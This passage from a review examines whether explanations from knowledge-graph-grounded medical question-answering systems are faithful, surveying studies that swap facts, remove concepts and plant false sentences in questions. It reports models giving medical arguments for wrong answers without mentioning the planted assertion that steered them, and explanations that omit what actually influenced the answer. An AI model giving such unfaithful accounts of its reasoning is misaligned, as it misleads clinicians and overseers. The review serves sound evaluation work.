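*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which tells the model to answer "using only the provided facts" and to list the facts it used. A program can easily check that each listed triple was in the prompt, but not that the model used it. As with the citations Wallat and colleagues studied, the model could answer the warfarin question from memory and then list the three matching triples because the prompt asked for a list.

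According to *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026), much of the research on systems given graph facts aims to retrieve relevant facts and give accurate final answers. A system can do both well and still give unfaithful reasons for its answers.

### When the graph has too few facts

The source of a written explanation can be complicated. *ReGraM* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system built from the small language model Llama 3.1 8B and the graph PrimeKG. The language model first assigns the question to one of five areas, such as drugs and therapy, and splits it into up to three sub-questions. For each sub-question, the software links the medical terms to PrimeKG and collects the triples connected to them. It ranks these by how closely they match the sub-question, how useful their type of relation tends to be in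 that area, and how little they repeat each other. The top 15 form a "region", and the model may not look up anything outside it.

The number of triples in the region determines how the model answers the sub-question.

| Triples in the region | Mode | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | KG-STRICT | The triples from the graph |
| 1 to 9 | HYBRID | Triples from the graph and triples the model proposes |
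| None | LLM-GUESS | The model's memory |

In the hybrid mode, the model is prompted to generate "general, high-level plausible triplets" if the known facts are insufficient. The model may use only concepts from the region and relations from a fixed list. Another copy of Llama, trained to judge whether triples are valid, scores each proposal and accepts it if the score is at least 0.5. The system revises and resubmits rejected triples for up to two rounds. The next prompt presents the accepted triples as "Verified Facts".

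Suppose PrimeKG had no connection between sulfamethoxazole and CYP2C9, but both concepts were in the region. The model could propose the missing triple, the reviewing model could accept it, and the explanation could cite it as a verified fact. The triple would be true, but its only support would be the output of two language models with the same origins, which may well share errors. The limits on concepts and relations don't prevent false triples, since "warfarin treats haemorrhage" satisfies both. A clinician would not find the proposed triple in PrimeKG, and the answer prompt doesn't mark which triples came from the model.

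Such an answer is therefore only partly grounded in the graph. A proposed triple might still reflect how the model reached its answer more closely than a retrieved one, since the model generated it along the way. But the clinician would then learn more from the explanation about the model and less about the medical evidence.

The third mode makes the source of its answers clearer, because the prompt tells the model to begin with "Based on general knowledge". However, a final prompt tells the model to combine the answers to the sub-questions into one conclusive answer and doesn't tell it to keep that warning.

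Lee and colleagues don't report how often each mode ran. By their measure, PrimeKG covers 68% of the drug and therapy area but only 16% of diseases and symptoms, so the fallback modes may matter most for diagnosis. The strict mode doesn't guarantee relevance either. PrimeKG has about 31 connections per concept, so one linked term will often fill the region, even if none of its triples answers the sub-question.

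ReGraM answers 54.4% of multiple-choice MedQA questions correctly, compared with 51.7% for KGARevion, an earlier system that also uses Llama and PrimeKG. Lee and colleagues did not test Llama without a graph or with unrelated triples, so this comparison can't show what PrimeKG's facts contribute. When they removed the preference for relations that suit the question's area, multiple-choice accuracy rose to 56.5%. But when the model had to write a short answer, the same change cut accuracy from 51.0% to 2.9%.

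They attribute this collapse to irrelevant triples taking over the region. If they are right, the facts strongly influence the written answers. But an accuracy of 2.9% is so low that the system may have stopped producing usable answers. Accuracy recovered to 12.2% when they also stopped splitting questions into sub-questions, which is hard to explain by the quality of the facts alone.

A test of 300 questions whose right answer was "none of the above" may also show the graph's influence. ReGraM scored 19.7%, against 22.0% for KGARevion. Lee and colleagues suggest that the graph region draws the model towards a plausible option within it. That would be a real but harmful effect of the graph, though the difference is only about seven questions.

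In one of their examples, the final answer contradicts the evidence. The system had to find a diagnosis that fits symptoms of chronic cystitis, a small bladder capacity and frequent urination. It retrieved triples linking interstitial cystitis to frequent urination, and its last intermediate answer named interstitial cystitis as the best fit, but its final answer was "chronic cystitis". A clinician who saw the evidence would notice the contradiction. But if the final step can depart from the evidence, it can also reach the answer the evidence supports for other reasons, and the clinician would have no contradiction to notice.

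### Removing parts of a path

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its explanations on whether removing graph information changes the answer. A language model extracted triples from StatPearls, a collection of clinical reference articles, to build a graph with 53,411 concepts and 133,287 connections, each labelled with the article it came from. For each question, the software finds the shortest path between the concepts mentioned in the question, rewrites the path as text and uses this as context for the answer. It then removes a concept (a node), a relation (an edge) or a whole triple (a sub-path) from the path, asks the question again and records whether the answer changes.

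The worked example is about a baby whose lungs are underdeveloped because of a lack of amniotic fluid, which in turn results from missing kidneys. Asked what to call this pattern, the model answers "an association", but the correct term is "a sequence", because each abnormality causes the next. The retrieved path connects the lungs to the amniotic fluid through a third condition, persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn.

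| Removed from the path | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An association |
| Persistent pulmonary hypertension | A sequence |
| The relation between it and the lack of fluid | A sequence |
| The whole triple containing that relation | An association |

The system's explanation describes persistent pulmonary hypertension as "the most important condition for answering the question". This may be faithful, since removing the condition changed the answer, but the answer changed from wrong to right, so the condition seems to have contributed to the error. A user would probably think the explanation means that the condition supports the answer. Like attention weights, the explanation shows the size of an effect but not its direction.

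It is also odd that removing a single part of the triple had an effect when removing the whole triple had none. Taking out a concept or relation leaves a broken phrase, and that may have changed the answer, rather than the missing fact. Balanos and colleagues also use the path's text to guide a search for documents, so a removal could change the answer by changing which documents the model receives. They don't report how often the answer changes when the path stays the same, which would show how much of the effect is due to chance.

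The researchers ran the test on questions from MedMCQA, the Indian medical entrance-exam benchmark, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, including medicine. For each example, they determined which type of removal changed the answer most often.

| Benchmark | Examples | Concept | Relation | Whole triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 128 | 41 | 30 | 57 |
| MMLU | 37 | 6 | 8 | 23 |

Removing whole triples most often had the largest effect, as expected, since it deletes the most. But each row adds up to the number of examples, so the counts only rank the three types of removal against each other. They would look the same whether removals changed half of all answers or very few, so they don't measure how much the model depends on its graph.

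The method is practical for an audit. It needs 19 or 20 calls to the language model per question, compared with 61 to 65 for RAG-Ex, an earlier method that deletes a few word fragments at a time from the retrieved text.

### Giving recent models the wrong facts

Canedo replaced whole sets of facts, much as Aglionby and Teufel did when they shuffled subgraphs. He tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. The 125 questions are not medical and use facts from Wikidata, a general-purpose public knowledge graph. The normal prompt contains 50 triples, including those that lead to the answer. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how well the words of the model's answer match the correct answer.

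| Triples in the prompt | Model told to use only these facts | Model may also use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| For this question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| For an unrelated question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

These prompted models do far worse with the wrong facts, whichever instruction they receive, whereas QA-GNN did about as well with shuffled subgraphs. Their answers also depend on specific triples. When Canedo kept the triples that lead to the answer and replaced up to about half of the prompt's facts with unrelated ones, the score changed by only 0.003. This is good evidence that the facts on a path can determine a prompted model's answer.

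Canedo's test with unrelated facts doesn't show that a model's answers always come from the triples it is given. A model told to use only the provided facts might have learned the answer in training and give it only if a matching triple is present. The triple would then permit the answer without being its source. A test with a relevant but false fact could distinguish this from real use of the triple. If the prompt gave the wrong capital for a country and the model repeated it, the answer would have come from the prompt.

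The models also had considerable knowledge of their own, since they scored 0.299 without any facts. That knowledge may matter more in medicine. The answer to a Wikidata question is usually at the end of a chain of triples, whereas a MedQA question lists the possible answers and requires the model to weigh a patient's findings. Canedo cites a clinical study by Mandarapu and Kunkunuru in which graph facts helped only when the model's training lacked the relevant knowledge. On standard medical questions, a current model may need the graph much less than these scores suggest. Zeng and colleagues' tests of UMLS facts in prompts can't show whether this is true, because they counted only questions that the models had first answered wrongly.

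### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

A researcher can also test a written explanation by comparing what it mentions with what changes the model's answer. For example, in *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age, character and skills but never gender.

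To measure this kind of mismatch, they break a question into concepts, such as the patient's age or vital signs. GPT-4o writes edited versions of the question in which one concept is different or missing. The causal effect of a concept is the average change in the model's answers:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|} \sum_{c'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

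Here $P(Y \mid x)$ is the probability of each answer to the original question $x$. The edited question $x_{c \to c'}$ replaces the concept's value $c$ with $c'$, and $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of answer probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical.

In the warfarin case, suppose the model answers "interaction" 90% of the time and "low platelet count" 10% of the time. If removing the INR changes these figures to 60% and 40%, the effect is

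$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31$$

The second quantity, the explanation-implied effect (EE), is how often the explanations present the concept as a reason for the answer, averaged over the original and edited questions. If nine in ten explanations cite the INR as a reason, its EE is 0.9.

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two quantities across its concepts. A score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts in line with their effects, and a negative score means they tend to cite the less influential ones. Because each question has only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across questions to make the estimates more stable.

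The researchers applied the method to 30 MedQA questions that describe a patient. For these questions, they only removed concepts, because it is hard to say how a small change in a clinical value should affect the answer. They collected 50 responses to each version of a question.

| Model | Faithfulness | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
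| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

All three models date from mid-2024 or earlier, so these numbers aren't a good basis for judging current systems. The ranking is also uncertain because the intervals overlap so much. The scores do show that explanations of medical answers can be related to what influenced the model and still be a poor guide to those influences.

One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists she is fat, and refuses food and further fluids. The model must choose the best long-term treatment. These are the results for three of the concepts.

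| Concept | Claude: effect | Claude: EE | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

The patient's mental status affected Claude's answers most, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which are both relevant to the case, so a clinician would see nothing wrong. The result for GPT-4o is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness. None of the three concepts changed its answers much, so the score for this question depends on very small differences.

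Removing a concept, like deleting a triple, can fail to reveal that the model used it. Without the INR of 7, for example, the black stools and the two drugs may be enough for the model to give the same answer. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are related, and suggest removing several together. They also found occasional errors in GPT-4o's edits.

*LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) scores the plausibility and faithfulness of written explanations separately. One explanation by Gemma 7B, a small and now old model, scored 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness. The plausibility score measures agreement with a reference explanation and consistency between responses, so a high score doesn't show that the explanation would convince a clinician.

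In *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026) use a test called early answering in a study that includes 100 MedQA questions. They give a model its own reasoning one step at a time and ask for the answer after each step. If the answer appears before the reasoning is complete, they count the reasoning as unfaithful. This seems too strict for medicine, where several findings often point to the same diagnosis. A doctor may be sure after the second finding and still have good reason to cite the third.

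### False statements added to medical questions

Matton and colleagues removed information from the question. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) instead added a false sentence and checked whether the model followed it and whether its explanation mentioned it. They used 8,627 questions from MedMisBench, a benchmark of medical questions with misleading additions that clinicians have reviewed.

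The added sentence either gave fabricated evidence for a wrong option or stated without evidence that the option was correct. In the warfarin question, the fabricated evidence for "low platelet count" might be an invented lab result, while the unsupported statement would only name that option as the answer.

The models tested were GPT-5.4, the larger open model gpt-oss-120b, and R1-14B, a smaller version of DeepSeek's reasoning model. The table shows how often each model chose the false option.

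| Model | After fabricated evidence | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

Without the added sentence, the models rarely chose the false options. GPT-5.4 resisted false evidence fairly well but followed a bare assertion about half the time. The same kind of assertion raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the false option by 71 percentage points when it came from an authority, 53 when it had no particular source, and only 4 when it came from the patient.

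Linzmayer and Elhadad then took 1,153 questions where the added sentence had no particular source and checked whether the responses mentioned it. For fabricated evidence, repeating or paraphrasing the claim counted as a mention. For an assertion, the response had to refer to the assertion itself. GPT-4.1 judged the responses, and its judgments agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 100 questions.

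In the table below, "silent" responses are those that don't mention the added sentence. The last column is the product of the previous two, which is the share of all responses that were both silent and wrong in the way the added sentence suggested.

| Model and added sentence | Silent | Silent responses with the false answer | Silent with the false answer, of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B, evidence | 10% | 9% | 1% |
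| R1-14B, assertion | 73% | 88% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b, evidence | 54% | 15% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, assertion | 93% | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4, evidence | 52% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, assertion | 87% | 61% | 53% |

GPT-5.4 failed to mention fabricated evidence in 52% of its responses, but nearly all of those responses had not adopted the false answer, so the omission did not necessarily conceal an influence on the answer. After a bare assertion, however, about half of all GPT-5.4's responses gave the false answer without mentioning the assertion. The reader would see a medical argument for the wrong option and no sign of the assertion that had prompted it.

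Reasoning models also write a trace, a long intermediate text that comes before the response. The two open models left the added sentence out of most of their responses, but out of only 2% to 19% of their traces. Outsiders cannot read GPT-5.4's full trace. A second language model looking for answers steered by outside influence generally did best when it had both the trace and guidance on what to look for.

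A false sentence added to a question can influence a reasoning trace that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad selected 40 traces in which R1-14B had reached the false answer without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the original question, and had the model finish the reasoning 30 times from each cut. The false answer reached a 50% chance about a third of the way through the median trace with fabricated evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through the median trace with an assertion. They did not compare these with traces from unaltered questions, so the later rise might just be when R1-14B normally settles on an answer.

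### What carries over to graph facts

Neither Matton and colleagues nor Linzmayer and Elhadad tested a system that receives facts from a knowledge graph, so we can't infer from their percentages how often such a system would give unfaithful reasons. A list of 15 or 50 triples is very different from one sentence at the end of a question, and a prompt that asks for evidence may lead the model to mention more of what it used.

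Language models can write sensible medical explanations that leave out something that strongly affected the answer, and adding triples to the prompt does not guarantee that they will stop. Developers should have to show that the explanations are faithful.

The methods also carry over with little change. In the method of Matton and colleagues, each triple could take the place of a concept. A tester would remove the triple about CYP2C9, measure how the answers change and count how often the explanations cite it. If the explanations nearly always cite the triple but removing it doesn't change the answers, the citation is suspect, though the model might have the same fact in memory. Replacing "inhibits" with "induces" in the triple would help separate the two cases, because a model that follows the false triple must be getting the fact from the prompt.

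One encouraging result is that when fabricated evidence led the models to a false answer, the response usually repeated the fabricated claim. A false triple is more like fabricated evidence than like a bare assertion, because it makes a medical claim. If the same pattern holds for triples, a false triple that misleads a model will often appear in the explanation. A clinician could then check it against a drug reference, or an automated fact-checker like the one in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* could test it.

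Other parts of a graph-supplied system are more like bare assertions. ReGraM's final prompt includes the answers to the sub-questions, and some of those may be guesses from memory. The final model could adopt such a guess and write a medical argument for it without mentioning where it came from. The heading "Verified Facts" might make the problem worse, since the models gave much more weight to statements with an authoritative source. Both concerns are inferences from a different setting, and the cystitis example shows that a model can also ignore an intermediate answer.

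### Tracing a diagnosis inside a model

All these tests change the input and observe the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead studied the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the model to find features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced the model's output. The result, which they call an attribution graph, is a diagram of a single computation and contains no stored medical facts.

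The diagram is a hypothesis, which Lindsey and colleagues test by changing features in the original model. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates Texas features and answers "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is direct evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step about the state. They also found a shortcut from the question to the answer that operated alongside this step, so even here a single path would not fully explain the answer.

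*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* includes a medical case in which the model has to choose another symptom to ask about. The case suggests pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy with high blood pressure. The model activated features for pre-eclampsia and for gallbladder and bile duct disease, without writing down any of these diagnoses. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for symptoms that would help confirm it, such as visual problems and protein in the urine. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's preferred question changed to one about reduced appetite, which fits gallbladder disease.

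The researchers showed, by changing the diagnosis, that the model had used it even though it appeared nowhere in the output. The same kind of test could in principle show whether a model that cites CYP2C9 also has an internal step about the enzyme. But the tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from the successes. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small part of what the model was doing. Tracing also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a hospital using a commercial system doesn't normally have.

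## Checking explanations against medical knowledge

Checking an explanation against drug references, guidelines or published studies can catch a false explanation before anyone acts on it, but can't show whether the model used the cited facts to reach its answer. Checking every statement by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it with the same kind of knowledge graph that supplies the explanations.

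### Scoring an answer claim by claim

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* describes a fact-checker called FAITH, which needs neither a reference answer nor access to the model. GPT-4o first breaks a response down into claims, each in the form of a triple. The software then matches the concepts in each claim to UMLS and finds the shortest path between them. It scores the claim from that path and averages the scores over the response. For a path of $n$ relations, the claim's score is

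$$\text{score} = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{u_n} + \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} \frac{g_j}{u_j}$$

Here $S$ is the average similarity between the numerical representations of the path's relations and that of the claim's relation. $C$ is a penalty with one term for each relation on the path. $u_j$ measures how closely the $j$-th relation is associated with the claim's relation, and $g_j$ is larger if the $j$-th relation leads to a central concept in the graph. A path through a very general concept scores low because such concepts connect almost everything.

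Suppose a response claims that sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, and the graph links the two directly. The path has no intermediate concepts, so the sum is empty and the score is $S \times u_1$.

Scores range from −1 to 1, and a negative score is supposed to mean that the claim contradicts medical knowledge. But $S$ is the only part of the formula that can be negative. Words with opposite meanings, such as "inhibits" and "induces", appear in similar sentences, so language models often represent them similarly. A claim that sulfamethoxazole *induces* CYP2C9 might therefore get a slightly lower positive score instead of a negative one.

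The average can also hide a dangerous error. If nine claims score 0.8 and a tenth claim, that a bleeding patient should take more warfarin, scores −0.5, the response still averages 0.67. The scores of individual claims are more useful to a clinician than the average.

FAITH's developers compared its scores with ratings from 20 UK clinicians, each with at least five years of practice. Each clinician rated five responses to questions from a pool of 16, and at least two clinicians rated each response. FAITH's scores correlated with the clinicians' ratings at 0.70, the highest of any automatic measure tested.

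The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each explanation they had scored below full marks for factual accuracy. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59, so it missed about four in ten of them. In 83.6% of the explanations, the marked claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest. But an explanation may not contain many more than five claims, and if it had eight, five chosen at random would include the marked one 62.5% of the time.

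FAITH leaves out any claim whose concepts it can't match to the graph. This avoids penalizing a claim just because UMLS lacks the concept, but a response can then score well even though FAITH has checked only part of it. Linking errors add to the problem, because FAITH scores a claim matched to the wrong concept as if it were a different claim.

The developers also damaged UMLS to test how much FAITH depends on it. FAITH's performance fell when they deleted a random 20% of the concepts and when they added 20% more relations at random. Deleting a concept makes claims about it uncheckable, while a false relation can create a shortcut that makes a false claim look well supported.

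### Counting unsupported statements

Clinicians can also judge the answers themselves. For *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues built a graph from 142 publications about ready-made traditional Chinese medicines for children with influenza. They asked the language model DeepSeek-Flash 80 questions twice, once on its own and once with facts from the graph. Three specialists in traditional Chinese paediatrics rated the answers without knowing whether the model had been given those facts.

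The specialists checked 80 pairs of answers, one from the plain model and one from the model supplied with a knowledge graph, for factual statements that lacked sufficient evidence. In 78 pairs, they found at least one such statement in 11 of the plain model's answers and none in the other model's. They couldn't reach a clear verdict on the remaining two pairs.

This is an advantage, but the graph-supplied answers were often poor. They averaged 3.05 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.02 for the plain model. Both results are possible because the prompt limited the model to the retrieved facts and required it to admit when they were insufficient. When the model declines to recommend a medicine, it avoids making an unsupported recommendation but doesn't help the child.

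The experiment can't separate the effect of the graph from that of the prompt, because only the model given the graph was told to stay within the evidence. In addition, 20 of the 80 questions asked where a piece of evidence came from, which a model without the publications could hardly know. The system may also sometimes make unsupported statements, even though it made none in 78 answers. If 2% of its answers contained one, a sample of 78 would have none about a fifth of the time.

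The model might do as well with passages from the publications as with a graph. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, using questions about recovery after surgery. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same source material through a graph, as passages of text, or through a hybrid of the two. Of their 250 questions, 200 were routine, 20 described emergencies, and 30 were ones the model was meant to decline because they had nothing to do with surgery.

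Three clinicians on the research team decided by majority vote whether each answer was correct, without knowing which system had produced it. The last column of the table comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which compared the answers with a reference and checked them for fabricated, contradictory or unsafe content.

| System | Correct, all questions | Correct, emergencies | Correct, unrelated questions | Hallucinations, according to Gemini |
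|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 56.0% | 65.0% | 93.3% | 43.6% |
| Text passages | 94.8% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 13.2% |
| Hybrid | 96.8% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 10.8% |

The graph did far worse than plain text. It failed every question about diet after surgery but got 90% of those about pain management right. Prabha and colleagues suggest that isolated facts are not enough when a patient needs advice that combines several instructions. Their graph was also simple, with five kinds of relation that a program extracted by fixed rules. They describe its result as the minimum to expect from such a system, and a better graph would probably have scored higher.

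The hybrid got five more questions right than the text system, a difference that was not statistically significant. For 44.8% of the questions, the hybrid returned the text system's answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that adding a graph to good text retrieval makes answers more accurate.

The hallucination figures need particular caution because Gemini was judging its own answers. It flagged 27 of the hybrid's answers, but the clinicians considered only 8 of the hybrid's answers in total wrong, so they must have found at least 19 of the flagged answers acceptable.

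### Comparing a model's reasoning with the graph

An explanation can also fail by leaving out an important fact, which checking individual claims won't detect. Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2026) built *VeriLLMed*, a tool for developers that looks for such gaps by comparing two sets of paths. They asked GPT-5-mini to answer 530 diagnostic questions from MedQA and give its reasoning as a chain of medical concepts. They then matched the concepts to iBKH, a graph that combines 18 sources.

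The software also builds reference paths by looking for the shortest routes through the graph from the symptoms and diseases in the question to the correct diagnosis. A language model then removes the routes that are irrelevant to the case. Comparison with these paths can reveal three kinds of error.

| Error | What the software detects |
|---|---|
| Missing | The model's reasoning omits a concept on the reference path that leads to the correct diagnosis but not to the model's wrong one |
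| Relation | The model moves between two concepts that no route in the graph connects |
| Branch | The model moves from a concept that can lead to the correct diagnosis to one that can't |

In one example, a developer noticed that when the model answered wrongly, its reasoning often left out fever. The wrong answers were mostly infections, while the correct ones were often inflammatory diseases that also cause fever. He added a few worked examples of such cases to the prompt. The model then correctly answered eight questions it had previously missed, and accuracy on the 530 questions rose from 81.5% to 84.3%.

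This shows that the tool can help a developer find a weakness. However, the developer in this case chose the new examples after studying errors on the same questions he used to measure the improvement. Xiang and colleagues present the case as a demonstration, not a controlled test. They also did not compare the new examples with unrelated worked examples, which might have raised accuracy too.

The fever may also have affected the answer even though the model left it out of its chain. Xiang and colleagues ask for chains of concepts because ordinary written explanations can be unfaithful, but a model can produce an unfaithful chain just as easily.

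The definitions depend heavily on the structure of the graph. The software treats some relations, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms, as running both ways. If the model takes a step along such a relation, it can always go back and continue to the correct diagnosis, so the step can't count as a branch error, however poor the reasoning. Conversely, a valid alternative route may count as an error if the graph lacks it. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or outdated relations can affect the results.

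The reference paths start from the known answer, so the method suits a developer working with examination questions. A clinician with a new patient doesn't yet have the correct diagnosis needed to build one.

### When every edge is true and the answer is wrong

A search through the graph can find a path to a wrong diagnosis as easily as to the right one. Suppose a 50-year-old woman has had severe itching and fatigue for months but has no rash. Her blood tests show antimitochondrial antibodies and raised alkaline phosphatase, which suggests a problem with the flow of bile. These findings point to primary biliary cholangitis, an autoimmune disease of the small bile ducts. A system answers "atopic dermatitis", the most common form of eczema, and displays the triple "atopic dermatitis – presents with – itching".

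That triple is true, and a fact-checker should give it a high score. But itching is a symptom of both diseases, so the triple doesn't favour eczema over the bile duct disease. The relation tells the clinician only that itching is possible in eczema. To choose between the diagnoses, she needs to know how well each explains all the findings:

$$\frac{P(\text{cholangitis} \mid \text{findings})}{P(\text{eczema} \mid \text{findings})} = \frac{P(\text{cholangitis})}{P(\text{eczema})} \times \frac{P(\text{findings} \mid \text{cholangitis})}{P(\text{findings} \mid \text{eczema})}$$

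Eczema is much more common than the bile duct disease, so the first ratio on the right is small. The second ratio is very large because the blood test results and the absence of a rash are expected with the bile duct disease but not with eczema. An ordinary triple contains none of these probabilities, and adding more true triples about itching cannot replace them.

Xiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5-mini's reasoning, which often went from itching to skin diseases when the reference paths led to autoimmune or other chronic diseases. Their software classed many of these steps as relation errors, but the same steps would have passed if the graph had linked itching to every disease that causes it.

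In *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 questions that linked a condition in a patient's laboratory results or X-ray reports to a drug relation in the knowledge graph PrimeKG. With only the patient's data or only the graph, performance was close to chance. With both, it improved by much more than their separate effects would predict. The experiment shows that a correct drug fact can be useless without the patient's results. It doesn't show how common such questions are, because these were designed to need both sources.

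An answer is justified only if the facts behind it are true, apply to this patient, and favour the chosen option over the others. Checking the graph's edges tests only whether the facts are true.

### How accurate are medical graphs?

Even that check is only as good as the graph. Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers mean different things by an error.

*MEDAKA* (2025) describes a graph of drug information that language models extracted. Human reviewers checked 3,549 of its triples and judged 96.6% correct, 2.5% partly correct and 0.9% incorrect.

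Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *MedKGent*, using the language model Qwen2.5-32B to extract triples from more than 10 million medical abstracts. Two reviewers with training in medicine and computer science read 1,000 of the abstracts and rated the 2,767 triples extracted from them. Each reviewer rated more than 86% correct or likely correct. They were judging whether a triple matched its abstract, so a triple that accurately repeated a study's mistaken finding would have passed.

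Errors accumulate along a path. If 86% of triples are valid and errors are independent, all three triples in a path like the warfarin one will be valid about 64% of the time ($0.86^3$). At *MEDAKA*'s rate of 96.6%, the figure is about 90%.

Older extraction programs did worse. *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*, published in 2020, reports on SemRep, the program used to build SemMedDB, a widely used database of triples from medical papers. On 500 test sentences, 55% of the triples SemRep extracted were exactly right. Allowing for interchangeable concepts and for mistakes in the test set raised this to 69%. The program also missed more than half of the relations it should have found.

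Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that five language models answered medical questions slightly more accurately when given triples from SemMedDB. A graph can therefore help a model answer questions even if many of its triples are wrong, perhaps because the wrong triples don't affect the answer or because a related concept is enough to prompt the right one. Higher benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee that the facts shown to a clinician are correct.

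The error rate can depend heavily on how an error is defined. In *ChronoMedKG*, Ahmed, Firoozbakht and colleagues (2026) built a graph that records the ages at which the features of a disease appear. They compared its age ranges with Orphadata, a reference database of rare diseases, for 2,563 diseases. Only 50.1% of the ranges fell entirely within the reference range. They counted a range as a real error only if it did not overlap the reference range and was more than ten years away from it, which was true of 7.3%. Most of the remaining differences came from comparing detailed ranges with broad categories, which seems a fair reason not to call them errors. But the remainder also includes 5.7% where a stray triple had distorted the range, and a clinician who saw that triple in an explanation would probably call it wrong.

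A wrong triple does more harm if the model relies on the graph. In one test by Du and colleagues, a model ranking five candidate answers put the correct one first 57.5% of the time. When they deleted the relation that held the answer, or replaced or shuffled the retrieved relations, this fell to between 18.5% and 29.9% (chance would give 20%). A model that relies this heavily on retrieved relations might also follow a false one. Suppose a graph wrongly listed fondaparinux as contraindicated in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction to heparin. Both drugs prevent clotting, and doctors sometimes use fondaparinux to replace heparin in these patients. The false triple could then steer the model away from a reasonable treatment and also appear in the explanation as the reason for avoiding it.

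### Facts without a date, dose or patient

An accurate triple can still leave out what a clinician needs to judge it. According to Ahmed and colleagues, none of the triples in PrimeKG includes a citation or a date. A reader therefore can't tell whether a triple comes from a few patients in 1995 or a large study in 2023.

*ChronoMedKG* attaches a paper to every triple, but only 1.6% of the triples have more than one supporting paper. The median publication year is 2015, and 24.1% of the triples rely on studies more than 20 years old. Old evidence can still be valid. The interaction between warfarin and sulfamethoxazole, for example, has been known for decades. But treatments change, and clinicians can use the publication dates to decide which facts to look up again.

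Missing detail about dose and severity can be just as important. Du and colleagues examined 28,582 intensive care stays. In 29.9% of them, the patient's laboratory results showed an organ problem that was missing from the coded diagnoses, and the patient received a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for that problem. Some of these prescriptions may have been mistakes, but others may have been sensible, because a drug can be safe at a lower dose or worth the risk in an emergency. A "contraindicated" relation without dose or severity doesn't distinguish between these cases.

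The way a graph is built can also remove detail. *MedKGent* allows only one relation between any two concepts, and a language model chooses which to keep if papers disagree. But both relations can be true. Some drugs that treat an irregular heartbeat can also cause one, and a graph limited to one relation must leave out either the benefit or the harm. Zhang and colleagues also point out that abstracts often omit doses and results for particular groups of patients.

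Their graph does give each triple a confidence score, but it isn't a measure of medical evidence. The initial score is the share of 50 attempts in which the language model extracted the triple from the same abstract. When another paper repeats the triple, the score rises:

$$s_{\text{new}} = 1 - (1 - s)(1 - s')$$

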